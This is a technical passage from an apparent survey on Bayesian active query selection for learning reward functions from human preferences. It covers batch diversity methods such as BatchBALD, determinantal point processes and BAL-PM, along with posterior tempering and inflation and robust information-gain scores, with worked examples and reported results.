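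The first image-classification tests of BatchBALD used batches of 10. On handwritten digits with two noisy copies of every image added, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD handled the copies. On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, while BALD needed 120 and 250. In a test with batches of 5 on a harder set of letters and digits with 47 classes, BALD again failed to beat random selection, and BatchBALD beat both.

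Joint scoring gets harder as batches grow. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible patterns and 320 have about $10^{96}$, so the system has to estimate the joint entropy from samples. The approximate posterior also limits the score. If it consists of $K$ equally weighted reward functions, no batch can have a joint EIG above $\ln K$, the most information needed to identify the right one. For an ensemble of five, the limit is 1.61 nats, and three good questions can provide most of that. Every remaining question then scores close to zero, and the order in which the system adds them means little.

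### Batches of two in the two-direction example

Suppose the system must send two questions before it sees either answer. A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 4, but the wrong posterior gives B a variance of 0.25.

| Batch | Actual gain (nats) | Sum of separate EIGs, right posterior | Joint EIG, wrong posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.549 | 0.693 | 0.549 |
| A and B | 1.151 | 1.151 | 0.458 |
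| B and B | 1.099 | 1.609 | 0.203 |

With the right posterior, adding up separate scores leads the system to ask about B twice. Joint scoring instead asks about A and B once each, which gathers 0.052 nats more. With the wrong posterior, joint scoring picks A twice, the same batch BALD would have chosen, and gathers 0.549 nats. This batch is the best possible one under the wrong posterior, so it satisfies the 63% guarantee, but it gathers only 48% of the available information.

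A batch with one question per direction yields 1.151 nats whichever posterior the system holds. Requiring such batches also works when the error recurs at every refit. Ten of them yield 3.056 nats, the same as greedy choice from the exact posterior, compared with 1.522 nats for a system without the rule whose approximation keeps collapsing B's variance to zero. The rule therefore adds 1.53 nats after 20 questions, while choosing 20% of questions at random adds 0.94 nats after 21 questions.

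The rule loses no information here because both directions are worth asking about. Suppose instead that earlier answers have nearly settled A, leaving it with a variance of 0.01. One question about each direction now yields 0.810 nats, while two questions about B would yield 1.099, so the rule loses 0.289 nats, or 26%. If the approximation has collapsed B, a system without the rule asks about A twice and learns only 0.010 nats, so the rule gains 0.800 nats. The rule is therefore worth having if such a collapse happens more than about 27% of the time.

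The example also assumes that the rule's directions are given. A real system has to get them from a feature space, and if two comparisons that differ in formality are at the same point in that space, no distance rule can distinguish them or favor asking about both.

### Clusters and determinants for robot rewards

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used batches to save time as well as questions. They learned linear rewards from comparisons between two robot trajectories. Choosing one comparison at a time kept the person waiting 79 to 189 seconds, and choosing ten at once cut this to 4 to 6 seconds per comparison.

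They describe each comparison by the difference between the features of its two trajectories, such as speed or distance to the lane, and measure ordinary distances between these vectors. The system scores 500,000 comparisons, keeps the 200 most informative, and picks ten of those in one of four ways:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest scores.
- Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central member of each.
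- Boundary medoid selection does the same with only the points on the outer edge of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two closest comparisons, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

In a simple simulated system, each of the four methods did better than the one listed before it, and choosing one comparison at a time did better than all of them. Bıyık and Sadigh also proved a guarantee for greedy selection and successive elimination, but it is very pessimistic because it uses only the fact that the highest-scoring comparison is always in the batch and counts the other nine as worthless. The guaranteed limit is therefore ten times as many questions as for one-at-a-time selection. Ten volunteers then answered 150 comparisons on each of two tasks. About 70 were enough to learn sensible driving and about 100 to learn where a person wanted a robot to toss an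 object.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, added a fifth method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions over sets that favour sets of dissimilar items. Let $s_i$ be the EIG of comparison $i$ and $S_{ij}$ the similarity of two comparisons, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 with distance. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a pair is proportional to a determinant:

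$$\det\begin{pmatrix} s_i^2 & s_i s_j S_{ij} \\ s_i s_j S_{ij} & s_j^2 \end{pmatrix} = s_i^2\, s_j^2\,(1 - S_{ij}^2)$$

Two copies of the same comparison have a determinant of zero, however informative each is. The system builds the batch greedily, at each step adding the comparison that raises the determinant most.

Biyik and colleagues simulated 100 random reward functions on each of five tasks, with 60 comparisons per run (90 on the hardest task). The determinant method beat all the others on four tasks, and successive elimination did best on the fifth, a lunar lander task. Greedy selection came last overall. They also searched for the batch with the highest joint EIG, which is BatchBALD's objective, and ranked this search third. They had limited its running time to that of their slowest method, so the result reflects the difficulty of the search more than the quality of the objective.

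These experiments show that diversity removes redundancy. They provide little evidence about inaccurate approximate posteriors, because the rewards had only three to six features and the system drew 1,000 samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which works well at that size.

The design would not give much protection anyway, because the distance rule chooses only from the 200 comparisons that score highest under the posterior. In the two-direction example, the wrong posterior scores A about three times as high as B. If the pool holds at least 200 comparisons about A, they fill the shortlist, and the distance rule picks ten different questions about A. Protection requires applying the distance rule to the whole pool, or at least to a shortlist drawn partly at random.

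Without the shortlist, the determinant can correct a moderate error. After one question about A, the determinant is larger for a question about B than for a second question about A if the two questions about A have a similarity above 0.95. But if the approximation has collapsed B, then $s_j = 0$ and the determinant is zero however far B is from A. Power acquisition failed for the same reason. A diversity term can make the system ask about a collapsed direction only if the system adds the term to the score.

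### BAL-PM: adding a bonus for unfamiliar prompts

Melo and colleagues add it. Their method, the Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling (BAL-PM), chooses among triples of a prompt $x$ and two replies $y_1, y_2$ by maximising

$$\hat U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\,\hat H(X_{\text{train}} \cup \{x\})$$

Here $\hat U$ is the ensemble's BALD score, and $\hat H$ estimates how widely the labelled prompts would be spread if $x$ were added to them. The system represents each prompt by a vector computed once from the last layer of a frozen language model. Preference labels don't affect these vectors, so errors in the reward posterior cannot affect $\hat H$.

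The estimate of $\hat H$ uses nearest neighbours. In a sparse region, a point's neighbours are far away, so large distances indicate a spread-out distribution. Measuring distances among the labelled prompts alone would work badly at first, when there are few of them, so Melo and colleagues measure distances in the whole pool. Leaving out constants, the term for prompt $x$ is

$$\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x) + 1\big)$$

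$D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour, and $n(x)$ is the number of already chosen prompts within that neighbourhood. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm, so the term favours prompts in sparse regions and penalises those with chosen neighbours. The parameter $d$ is nominally the dimension of the space, but Melo and colleagues tuned it and chose 1. Within a batch, the system keeps the BALD scores fixed and updates only the counts, which takes almost no computing time.

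The bonus is small. At the weight used, $\beta = 0.01$, the first neighbour chosen lowers a prompt's score by 0.010 nats, and a full neighbourhood lowers it by about 0.03. Crowding can therefore reverse a ranking only if the BALD scores differ by less than about 0.03 nats.

Subtracting a penalty for crowding still gives some protection against a collapse. Suppose A and B are two groups of prompts whose rewards must be learned separately. The prompts within each group are close together, and the approximation scores B at zero after every refit. The score for A falls with each answer, and after about 15 questions it drops below the crowding penalty, so the system switches to B. A multiplicative rule would never switch, because B's score would stay at zero. The advantage of subtracting fades as B also becomes crowded.

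The protection extends only to prompts. Length and formality in the earlier examples are properties of replies, and BAL-PM does not measure distance between replies. If the posterior has collapsed on a property of replies, spreading the prompts helps about as much as random selection would.

### Results on summaries

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the TL;DR dataset, which records people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. The pool contained 92,858 comparisons on about 14,000 posts. The system started with 320 labels and added 320 more in each of 75 rounds. After each round, they measured how much probability the model assigned to people's actual choices on 50,719 held-out comparisons. They did the same on 2,284 comparisons of news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, a kind of text absent from training. They repeated every run five times.

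| Base language model | Test data | Labels BAL-PM saved compared with random | BALD compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Reddit | 33% | No benefit |
| 7 billion parameters | News | 68% | Better, but behind BAL-PM as labels accumulated |
| 70 and 140 billion parameters | Reddit | 31–33% | No benefit |

With about 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a model trained on all 92,858. It beat PowerBALD and two other noisy versions of BALD on both test sets. Removing either the BALD score or the entropy term made results worse, and replacing the BALD score with total predictive entropy made them much worse. This makes sense because people agree on these comparisons only 60% to 75% of the time, and total entropy is high wherever people disagree. The method still worked when $\beta$ was ten times too large or too small.

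BALD went wrong by selecting the same prompts repeatedly. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch repeated some prompts around ten times. BAL-PM's batches contained no repeats for almost the whole run.

### Redundancy or a bad posterior?

Melo and colleagues attribute BALD's failure to biased approximate inference and to scoring questions individually but selecting them in batches. Their entropy term addresses both problems, so we can't tell from its success which one mattered. It therefore remains unclear whether diversity protects against a wrong posterior, since joint scoring with a perfect posterior might have saved just as many labels.

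By a rough calculation, redundancy alone could explain the Reddit result. If repeated prompts added no information, then the 70% of BALD's labels that went to distinct prompts were as useful as a full set of random labels, and BALD without repeats would have needed 30% fewer labels than random selection. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer. The assumption is too strong, because repeated prompts come with different replies and so do add some information, but the two figures are close enough that we can explain the result without a bad posterior.

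BAL-PM's lead over PowerBALD is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. PowerBALD's added noise also breaks up repeats, so the remaining gap might come from errors in the scores, but it might equally arise because noise is a clumsy way to remove repeats. On a small enough pool, running BALD with the same ensemble but one question per batch would settle the matter, because it removes redundancy within a batch and leaves the posterior error in place. A second run could keep the batches of 320 and improve only the posterior.

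Such repeats also occur outside this dataset. *SPROUT* (2026) selects prompts for training image generators, using an automatic reward instead of human answers. It found that taking the top-scoring prompts gave each batch far fewer distinct prompts than its randomised selection did. The top-scoring prompts also changed erratically depending on the labels already collected.

### Nonsense prompts that look new

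The main weakness Melo and colleagues name is that the entropy term depends on the quality of the language model's vectors. If nonsensical prompts are scattered across the vector space instead of falling in one cluster, each looks unfamiliar, and the term gives them all high scores. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for seeing new things stays in front of a screen of static because every frame is new.

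Counting neighbours doesn't fix this, because nonsense prompts are scattered and labelling one doesn't give the next a close neighbour. Annotators would spend their time choosing between replies to gibberish. Melo and colleagues expect better language models to reduce the problem by grouping such prompts together. That seems plausible for obvious gibberish, but a pool of real user prompts also contains rare, useless prompts that make sense. A simple filter on the pool is probably worth having with any model.

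### When coverage beats uncertainty

*Uncertainty Herding* provides the clearest measurements of both sides of the trade, though on images. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) start from coverage, which is high when every example in the pool has a labelled example near it, and weight each example by how uncertain the model is about it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x')$$

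$S$ is the set of labelled examples, and $k_\sigma$ is a similarity that falls to zero beyond a radius of about $\sigma$. Setting the uncertainty $U$ to 1 everywhere gives MaxHerding, which considers only coverage. With a tiny radius, each example covers only itself, so the rule picks the most uncertain examples. Selecting examples greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible weighted coverage, minus an error that shrinks as the pool grows.

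The table shows average accuracy in percentage points above random selection, with the range over five image datasets. "Margin" picks the examples where the model's top two classes have the closest probabilities. "Coreset" picks the example farthest from every labelled one.

| Method | Few labels | Many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Margin (uncertainty only) | −0.4 to +1.8 | 0.0 to +2.5 |
| MaxHerding (coverage only) | +2.1 to +10.6 | −2.2 to +1.0 |
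| Coreset (distance only) | −6.6 to −1.4 | −12 to −2.7 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +3.1 to +11.2 | +0.8 to +3.0 |

Coverage beat uncertainty by 2.3 to 8.8 points, depending on the dataset, when labels were few and the model's uncertainty was least reliable, but lost by 0.5 to 3.3 points when labels were plentiful. These differences come closest to measuring how much a diversity rule protects against posterior errors and how much efficiency it loses. However, margin is a cruder score than EIG, and some of its early failures may again come from redundant batches. Coreset's results show how much selecting remote points can hurt performance, which is the same problem as selecting nonsense prompts.

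Uncertainty Herding automatically shifts between coverage and uncertainty sampling. It holds out some of its labels, checks whether the model's predicted probabilities match them, and flattens the predictions if the model is overconfident. A poor model then has nearly the same uncertainty everywhere, so the method chooses queries by coverage alone. The method sets its coverage radius to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples, so the radius shrinks as labels accumulate. When the amount of flattening and the radius were both fixed, the method did slightly worse than MaxHerding with few labels and worse than margin sampling with many.

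Two details would cause problems with preference data. First, the held-out labels come from questions that the system chose, so they provide no information about regions where it has asked no questions. Second, if the features describe only the prompt, two labelled comparisons that share a prompt are at distance zero, so the radius drops to zero and the rule immediately stops accounting for coverage. This could happen in the first batch with the Reddit pool, which has six or seven comparisons per post.

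Letting the diversity requirement fade assumes that more labels will correct the error in the approximate posterior. In BAL-PM, too, the entropy term matters most in the early rounds and less as the system runs out of unfamiliar prompts. An approximation that makes the same mistake at every refit needs protection that lasts, such as choosing a share of the queries at random.

### Keeping count of directions

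Recent work on language-model preferences often diversifies questions using a matrix that tracks which directions they have covered. Let $z$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two replies. For a linear Bradley-Terry reward, a question whose first reply has a predicted win probability of $p$ adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers determine the reward weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes D-optimal design, which picks the questions that maximize the determinant of this matrix. This favors diverse questions because another question in a direction already covered barely raises the determinant.

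For Gaussian answers, with the prior's precision included in the matrix, maximising the determinant is the same as maximising the joint EIG, so the two kinds of diversity coincide. The protection depends on where the matrix comes from. If the system rebuilds the matrix from the list of questions already asked, it still reflects the lack of questions about B, but if the system takes it from an approximate posterior, the posterior's collapse carries over.

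The factor $p(1-p)$ reintroduces some of the posterior's errors. It is 0.25 for a predicted even split and 0.048 for a prediction of 95%, so a confident mistake makes a question look about five times less useful than it is. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) accept this deliberately. They apply the Fisher information to the final layer of a neural reward model and argue that good comparisons should both explore the feature space and have moderate reward differences. Allowing comparisons between replies to different prompts markedly improved efficiency. *ActiveDPO* (2025) keeps a similar record in the model's gradient space and down-weights directions that earlier questions explored. Those gradients depend on the current model, so the distances now depend on what it has learned. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are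 for deep reward models.

In robotics, *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) selects comparisons that are relevant to the robot's current behaviour, uncertain under the reward model, and different from one another according to a clustering filter. The paper reports better results than earlier methods for the same number of questions, but because it makes three changes at once, the gain is again little evidence for the effect of diversity alone.

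### The price of covering settled directions

The 26% loss in the two-direction example grows with the number of settled directions. Suppose there are 100 directions, 10 with a variance of 4 and 90 with a variance of 0.01. Asking one question per direction gathers 8.5 nats. Spending all 100 questions on the 10 uncertain directions gathers 18.6 nats, so full coverage loses 54% of the information. Language-model feature spaces have thousands of dimensions, and a person's preferences probably depend on far fewer.

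In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) raise a related objection to D-optimal designs and to G-optimal designs, which minimise the largest prediction variance. Both select comparisons by the width of the confidence interval for the reward difference, regardless of where the interval lies. If the interval runs from 1 to 5 for one comparison and from −0.2 to 0.3 for another, these designs favour the first, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun instead divide the width by the size of the reward difference, which directs questions to near-ties. They prove a bound on the number of labels needed to get every winner right, and their algorithms beat existing methods on real preference data.

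The skipped questions may still be useful, depending on how the reward will be used. Picking the better of two replies requires knowing only which has the higher reward, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference, which an interval from 1 to 5 leaves very uncertain. Skipping questions also relies on the estimate being accurate. If an underdispersed posterior puts the interval at 1 to 5 when the true difference is −1, Zhao and Jun's criterion treats the comparison as settled, while a design that counts questions would still ask about it.

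## Tempering or inflating the posterior

If an approximate posterior is too narrow, the obvious remedy is to widen it. Covariance inflation does this after the computation: the system multiplies the posterior covariance $\Sigma$ by a factor $c > 1$ and leaves the centre where it was. Tempering acts during the computation. It raises the likelihood to a power $\omega$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_\omega(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i \mid q_i, \theta)^{\omega}$$

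With $\omega = 1/2$, two answers count as one. The Gibbs posterior goes a step further and replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss $\ell$ that measures how badly $\theta$ fits an answer:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\exp\Big(-\omega \sum_i \ell_\theta(q_i, y_i)\Big)$$

Statisticians then call $\omega$ the learning rate. Tempering is the special case $\ell = -\log p$.

An example with a single Gaussian shows how the two kinds of widening differ. Suppose the prior for one reward weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the user gives four numerical answers that average 1, each with noise variance 1.

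| Posterior | Centre | Variance | Variance of a weight with no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Tempered, $\omega = 1/2$ | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Inflated, $c = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |

Tempering pulls the estimate back towards the prior and never makes this posterior wider than the prior. Inflation keeps the estimate but makes a weight not yet queried more uncertain than it was under the prior. If $c = 1/\omega$, the difference fades as answers accumulate. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as one algorithm, which is exactly right if the prior is also widened by the factor $c$.

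### One factor never changes the best next question

Let the answer to query $q$ be a number with mean $z_q^\top\theta$ and known Gaussian noise variance $\sigma_q^2$. Its EIG is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = \tfrac12 \ln(1 + s_q), \qquad s_q = \frac{z_q^\top \Sigma z_q}{\sigma_q^2}$$

Multiplying $\Sigma$ by $c$ turns this into $\tfrac12\ln(1 + c\,s_q)$. For any positive $c$, this still rises with $s_q$, so the ranking doesn't change and the query with the largest $s_q$ still has the highest EIG. Inflation therefore neither makes the choice of a single question of this kind less efficient nor protects it against errors in the posterior.

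Inflating the posterior by a single factor changes its size but not its shape, so it can't correct an error in the shape. In the two-direction example, the wrong posterior gives A a variance of 1 and B a variance of 0.25. Multiplying both by 100 raises the scores to 2.31 and 1.63 nats, and the system still asks about A. The two comparisons about length and formality that tied under the mean-field posterior also stay tied, whatever the factor. If the approximation has collapsed B's variance to zero, it remains zero after inflation.

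The proof assumes that the system inflates the covariance only when it scores questions, so it no longer applies if later updates start from the inflated covariance. Inflating the wrong posterior once by 4 gives A a variance of 4 and B a variance of 1. A single answer about A then cuts its variance to 0.8, so the second question is about B. Without inflation, the system would have asked about A three times. Inflation reduces the weight of the old information, so new answers at full weight quickly outweigh it. A system that refits from scratch after every answer does not benefit in this way, because each refit reintroduces the same error.

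### Where the width does matter

The proof does not cover batches, because the joint EIG of two questions depends on more than one variance. Under the wrong posterior, inflated by $c$, asking about A twice scores $\tfrac12\ln(1+2c)$, and a mixed batch, which asks about each direction once, scores $\tfrac12\ln[(1+c)(1+c/4)]$. The mixed batch scores higher once $c$ exceeds 3, and choosing it raises the actual gain from 0.549 to 1.151 nats. Inflating the correct posterior loses nothing, since the system would pick the mixed batch without inflation. If the wrong posterior gives B zero variance, the mixed batch never scores higher.

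It also doesn't apply to yes-or-no answers, because their EIG depends on both the predicted reward difference and its variance. The scores below use Houlsby and colleagues' approximation with a probit response curve.

| Comparison | Mean predicted difference | Variance | EIG (nats) | EIG with $c = 4$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.282 |
| Apparently clear winner | 2 | 1.25 | 0.104 | 0.299 |

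Inflation reverses the order of the queries, so the system returns to comparisons whose winner looked clear. This wastes queries unless the confident prediction was wrong. Tempering has a stronger effect because it also shrinks the predicted difference.

In Thompson sampling, the width of the posterior directly affects which arm the sampler chooses. If the posterior mean of the gap between two arms is two standard deviations above zero, the sampler takes the apparently worse arm 2.3% of the time. With $c = 4$, it does so 16% of the time. The overdispersed posterior of Phan and colleagues shows that a posterior can be made too wide.

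The width of the posterior also determines when the system stops asking. Suppose it stops asking about a direction once the next question there would provide less than 0.02 nats of information. With numerical answers and noise variance 1, this happens when the posterior variance falls to 0.041, which takes 24 answers if the variance started at 1. If the variance is inflated by a factor of 2, it takes 49. This is a sensible stopping point for someone who suspects that the posterior is overconfident by about that much, but if the suspicion is wrong, the system collects about twice as many labels as it needs.

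### Counting answers at half weight

Tempering can increase the harm from an overconfident starting posterior, because it leaves the initial overconfidence in place and weakens the evidence that would correct it. In the two-direction example, the system begins with a precision (one over the variance) of 1 for A and 4 for B, although B's correct precision is 0.25. If the system counts each new answer at half weight, A's precision rises by 0.5 per answer instead of 1, and it reaches B's after six questions about A instead of three. Those six answers provide 0.973 nats of information. Without tempering, the system would have gathered at least 1.701 nats from six questions, so tempering loses at least 0.73 nats.

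The result is different if the overconfidence came from counting earlier answers too often. Suppose the prior and one vague early answer each contribute 0.125 to B's correct precision, but a logging fault entered the answer 31 times, so the total is again the faulty 4. Giving every record, old and new, a weight of one quarter lowers B's precision to 1.09, and the system moves to B after one question about A. A weight of one half corrects too little here, and the system still asks three questions about A first. More commonly, this fault occurs when a model treats near-copies of a comparison, or one annotator's repeated habits, as independent evidence. Strictly speaking, that is misspecification, because the model wrongly assumes independence.

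### Why linear Thompson sampling pays for width

The strongest theoretical case for inflation comes from linear bandits, where the mean reward is a weighted sum of an action's $d$ features. If the true weights are drawn from the algorithm's prior and the noise is as assumed, the regret of Thompson sampling grows like $d\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) recounts that, for the worst case over all true weights, Agrawal and Goyal in 2013 and Abeille and Lazaric in 2017 proved a bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Their proofs cover only a version of Thompson sampling that multiplies the posterior standard deviation by about $\sqrt d$, and so the variance by about $d$.

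The factor must be this large for a geometric reason. Thompson sampling explores well if the sampled weights overestimate the best action often enough. Whether they do depends on the error, which is the vector from the posterior mean to the true weights, and the random step, which is the vector from the posterior mean to the sample. In $d$ dimensions, a random step has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along any particular action, while the error, in the worst case, points along the best action. Stretching the step by $\sqrt d$ makes its component along the best action large enough to offset the error with constant probability.

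The bound in *A General Theory of the Stochastic Linear Bandit and Its Applications* (2020) contains the factor $1/\sqrt{\Phi(-\rho/\iota)}$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, $\iota$ multiplies the posterior standard deviation, and $\rho$, roughly $\sqrt d$ for $d$ weights, limits the size of the error. With 50 weights and no inflation ($\iota = 1$), this factor is over a million. Setting $\iota = \rho$ reduces it to 2.5, but another factor in the bound grows with $\iota$.

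Hamidi and Bayati built cases in which uninflated sampling fails, which a bad bound alone would not prove. In one of them, the algorithm assumes noise of variance 1, but the observations are noiseless. The weights come in pairs. The algorithm observes each member of a pair once, then observes again whichever one its sample ranks higher. Because it expects noise, it shrinks its first estimates towards zero, and observing the apparently larger weight again raises that weight's estimate. The estimated sum of each pair ends up too high by 0.054 on average.

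In each round, the algorithm then chooses between an action with zero reward and one whose reward is minus the sum of all the weights, scaled by the square root of the number of pairs. The small biases add up, so with 10,000 pairs the average estimate for the second action is about six sampling standard deviations below zero, although its true value is positive half the time. Choosing the zero-reward action gives the algorithm no information, so it can keep choosing that action for a number of rounds exponential in $d$.

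The algorithm in this example assumed noisier data than it got, so its posterior is already wider than a correct model would have made it. Inflating it still helps because large enough random steps can override a bias from any source, but this is an inefficient way to deal with bias.

Jaiswal and colleagues reach the same rate by tempering with $\omega = 1/d$, and show that the extra factor is then unavoidable. Their hard case has $d$ weights of unknown sign, each of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$, and the best action matches every sign. When $\omega d$ stays bounded, a sample gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong in every round, so the total regret is $d \times \sqrt{d/T} \times T = d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to a constant. The extra regret comes from the same posterior width that prevents the exponential failures.

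Real problems are often kinder. Hamidi and Bayati prove that near-constant inflation is enough under two main conditions. The best action must vary, so that it rarely lines up with any fixed direction. The posterior must also not be "thin", which they measure by

$$\psi(\Sigma) = \sqrt{\frac{\text{largest variance in any direction}}{\text{average variance over directions}}}$$

The value of $\psi$ is 1 when all directions are equally uncertain and at most $\sqrt d$. The modified algorithm inflates the posterior modestly while $\psi$ is small and fully otherwise. In a simulation with 50 weights and 100 random actions per round, $\psi$ stayed close to 1 in later rounds, and the modified algorithm's regret was much closer to that of uninflated sampling than to that of full inflation.

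$\psi$ is a poor warning signal for active querying. It rises when a few directions are far more uncertain than the rest, but if an approximation collapses the uncertainty in 10 of 100 otherwise equal directions to zero, $\psi$ only rises from 1 to 1.05.

The dimension factor is poorly suited to learning a reward because it guards against never trying the best action, whereas a system that maximises EIG queries whatever is uncertain, good or bad. It would also leave too little information from the usual number of labels. With the 512 final-layer parameters used by Cercola and colleagues, $\omega = 1/d$ makes 512 answers count as one. Adding an explicit uncertainty bonus, covered in the next section, avoids the random step and therefore the extra $\sqrt d$.

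### The Gibbs expected information gain

So far the exponent has changed the posterior and left the definition of EIG alone. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change both. Their Gibbs EIG is the average divergence from the current distribution to the next Gibbs posterior:

$$\mathrm{GEIG}(q) = \sum_y w(y \mid q)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\theta \mid y, q)\,\|\,\pi(\theta)\big), \qquad w(y \mid q) \propto \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, e^{-\omega \ell_\theta(q, y)}$$

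An integral replaces the sum when answers are continuous. The weights $w$ add up to 1 and give less influence to answers that are suspect under the loss, so they are not the predicted probabilities of the answers. With $\omega = 1$ and the log-likelihood loss, the formula returns the ordinary EIG. As $\omega$ goes to zero, every question's score goes to zero, because the system no longer learns from the answers. In the earlier comparison, where two reward functions predict 90% and 10%, tempering with $\omega = 1/2$ lowers the score from 0.368 nats to 0.131.

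Their preferred loss is weighted score matching. It compares the slope of the model's log-density, as the answer varies, with the slope of the true density, and a rearrangement removes the unknown true density from the formula. Each answer gets a weight

$$r = \omega\left(1 + \frac{(y - \gamma)^2}{k^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $\gamma$ is the predicted answer and $k$ sets how far from it an answer can fall before it loses influence. An earlier method tied $k$ to the model's own predicted spread. With few data that spread shrinks before the prediction is any good, so the system dismisses sound answers as outliers. Barlas and colleagues instead lower $k$ on a fixed schedule. Since the loss needs a slope in $y$, it cannot handle yes-or-no answers at all, and a preference learner is left with tempering or another loss.

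In the linear regression test, the system started from a prior far from the truth and chose ten measurements. The table gives the distance between predicted and true answers, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (lower is better) and averaged over 90 runs.

| Questions chosen by | Update | Model correct | Outliers added | Wrong noise model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | Ordinary | 0.134 | 0.548 | 0.162 |
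| Gibbs EIG | Tempered, $\omega = 0.8$ | 0.189 | 0.571 | 0.177 |
| Gibbs EIG | Weighted score matching | 0.077 | 0.480 | 0.113 |
| EIG | Weighted score matching | 0.081 | 0.499 | 0.131 |
| Random | Weighted score matching | 0.107 | 0.573 | 0.140 |

Most of the improvement comes from the update: once the system uses weighted score matching, replacing EIG with the Gibbs EIG lowers the error by only 0.004 to 0.019, about one standard error or less. Plain tempering was worse than the ordinary method when the model was correct and no better otherwise, as expected when a bad prior makes fast learning valuable.

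A drug-concentration task with five measurements shows the drawback more clearly. Barlas and colleagues set $\omega = 0.2$ because half the measurements in one scenario were outliers. In that scenario, weighted score matching cut the error from 0.516 to 0.367. With a correct model and clean data, the same settings tripled the error from 0.111 to 0.348.

In the task closest to reward learning, a simulated shopper compared two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale, ten times. Tempering with $\omega = 0.6$ gave the lowest squared error both when 40% of the answers were contaminated and when the noise model was wrong. Choosing queries at random with the same tempered update was its main competitor, and the ordinary EIG often did worse than both. This suggests that EIG can be unreliable when the model is wrong, but it also gives reason to doubt that the robust score adds much beyond the tempered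 update.

### A worst-case score from a game against nature

Barlas and colleagues choose their loss and learning rate by judgement, whereas *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives tempering from a worst-case argument. An experimenter picks a rule for choosing questions. An imaginary opponent, "nature", then picks the true joint distribution of rewards and answers to make the answers as uninformative as possible. This distribution must stay within a set Kullback-Leibler distance of the experimenter's model, averaged over the questions asked. Without that limit, nature would make the answers independent of the reward.

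To solve the game, they replace the limit by a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of distance. Nature's best reply is then a geometric blend of the experimenter's model and a world in which answers carry no information, with weight $\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$ on the model. Two results follow. The right update against this opponent is the tempered posterior with exponent $\alpha$. And the value of a question is a quantity called Sibson's $\alpha$-mutual information:

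$$I_\alpha(q) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha - 1}\ln \sum_y \Big(\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid \theta, q)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this score becomes the ordinary EIG. Close to 1, it is roughly the EIG minus $(1-\alpha)/2$ times the variance of the information gained, so it penalizes questions whose information gain varies widely. It differs from the Gibbs EIG with the same exponent. For the 90%-or-10% comparison with $\alpha = 1/2$, it is 0.223 nats, while the Gibbs EIG is 0.131 nats.

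The two scores agree when answers are linear-Gaussian. For a single question, both reduce to $\tfrac12\ln(1 + \alpha s_q)$, the formula from the ranking proof with a factor $\alpha$ below 1, so neither can change which question comes first. In a batch, a small $\alpha$ works against protection. Under the correct posterior of the two-direction example, any $\alpha$ below 0.75 makes the system ask about B twice instead of covering both directions, which loses about 0.05 nats. Under the wrong posterior, the system asks about A twice at every $\alpha$.

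With discrete outcomes, using the robust score can change the chosen experiment a great deal. Abdulsamad and colleagues split 100 participants between two versions of a product, where the real outcomes varied more than the model assumed. Maximizing the ordinary EIG placed 41 participants in the first group. Maximizing the robust score at $\alpha = 0.147$ placed none there, and the average error fell from 0.106 to 0.071. Maximizing the Gibbs EIG at the same exponent placed 39 there and reduced the error to 0.076. This is about six sevenths of the improvement with almost the original split, which again suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the tempered update, not the choice of experiment.

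They also deal with noise in the estimated score by using softmax acquisition, which draws questions with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \tilde I}$, where $\tilde I$ is the estimate. However, they set $\lambda$ to a million, which makes a question scoring 0.001 nats below the best $e^{1000}$ times less likely to be drawn, so almost no random coverage remains.

### What carries over to approximation error

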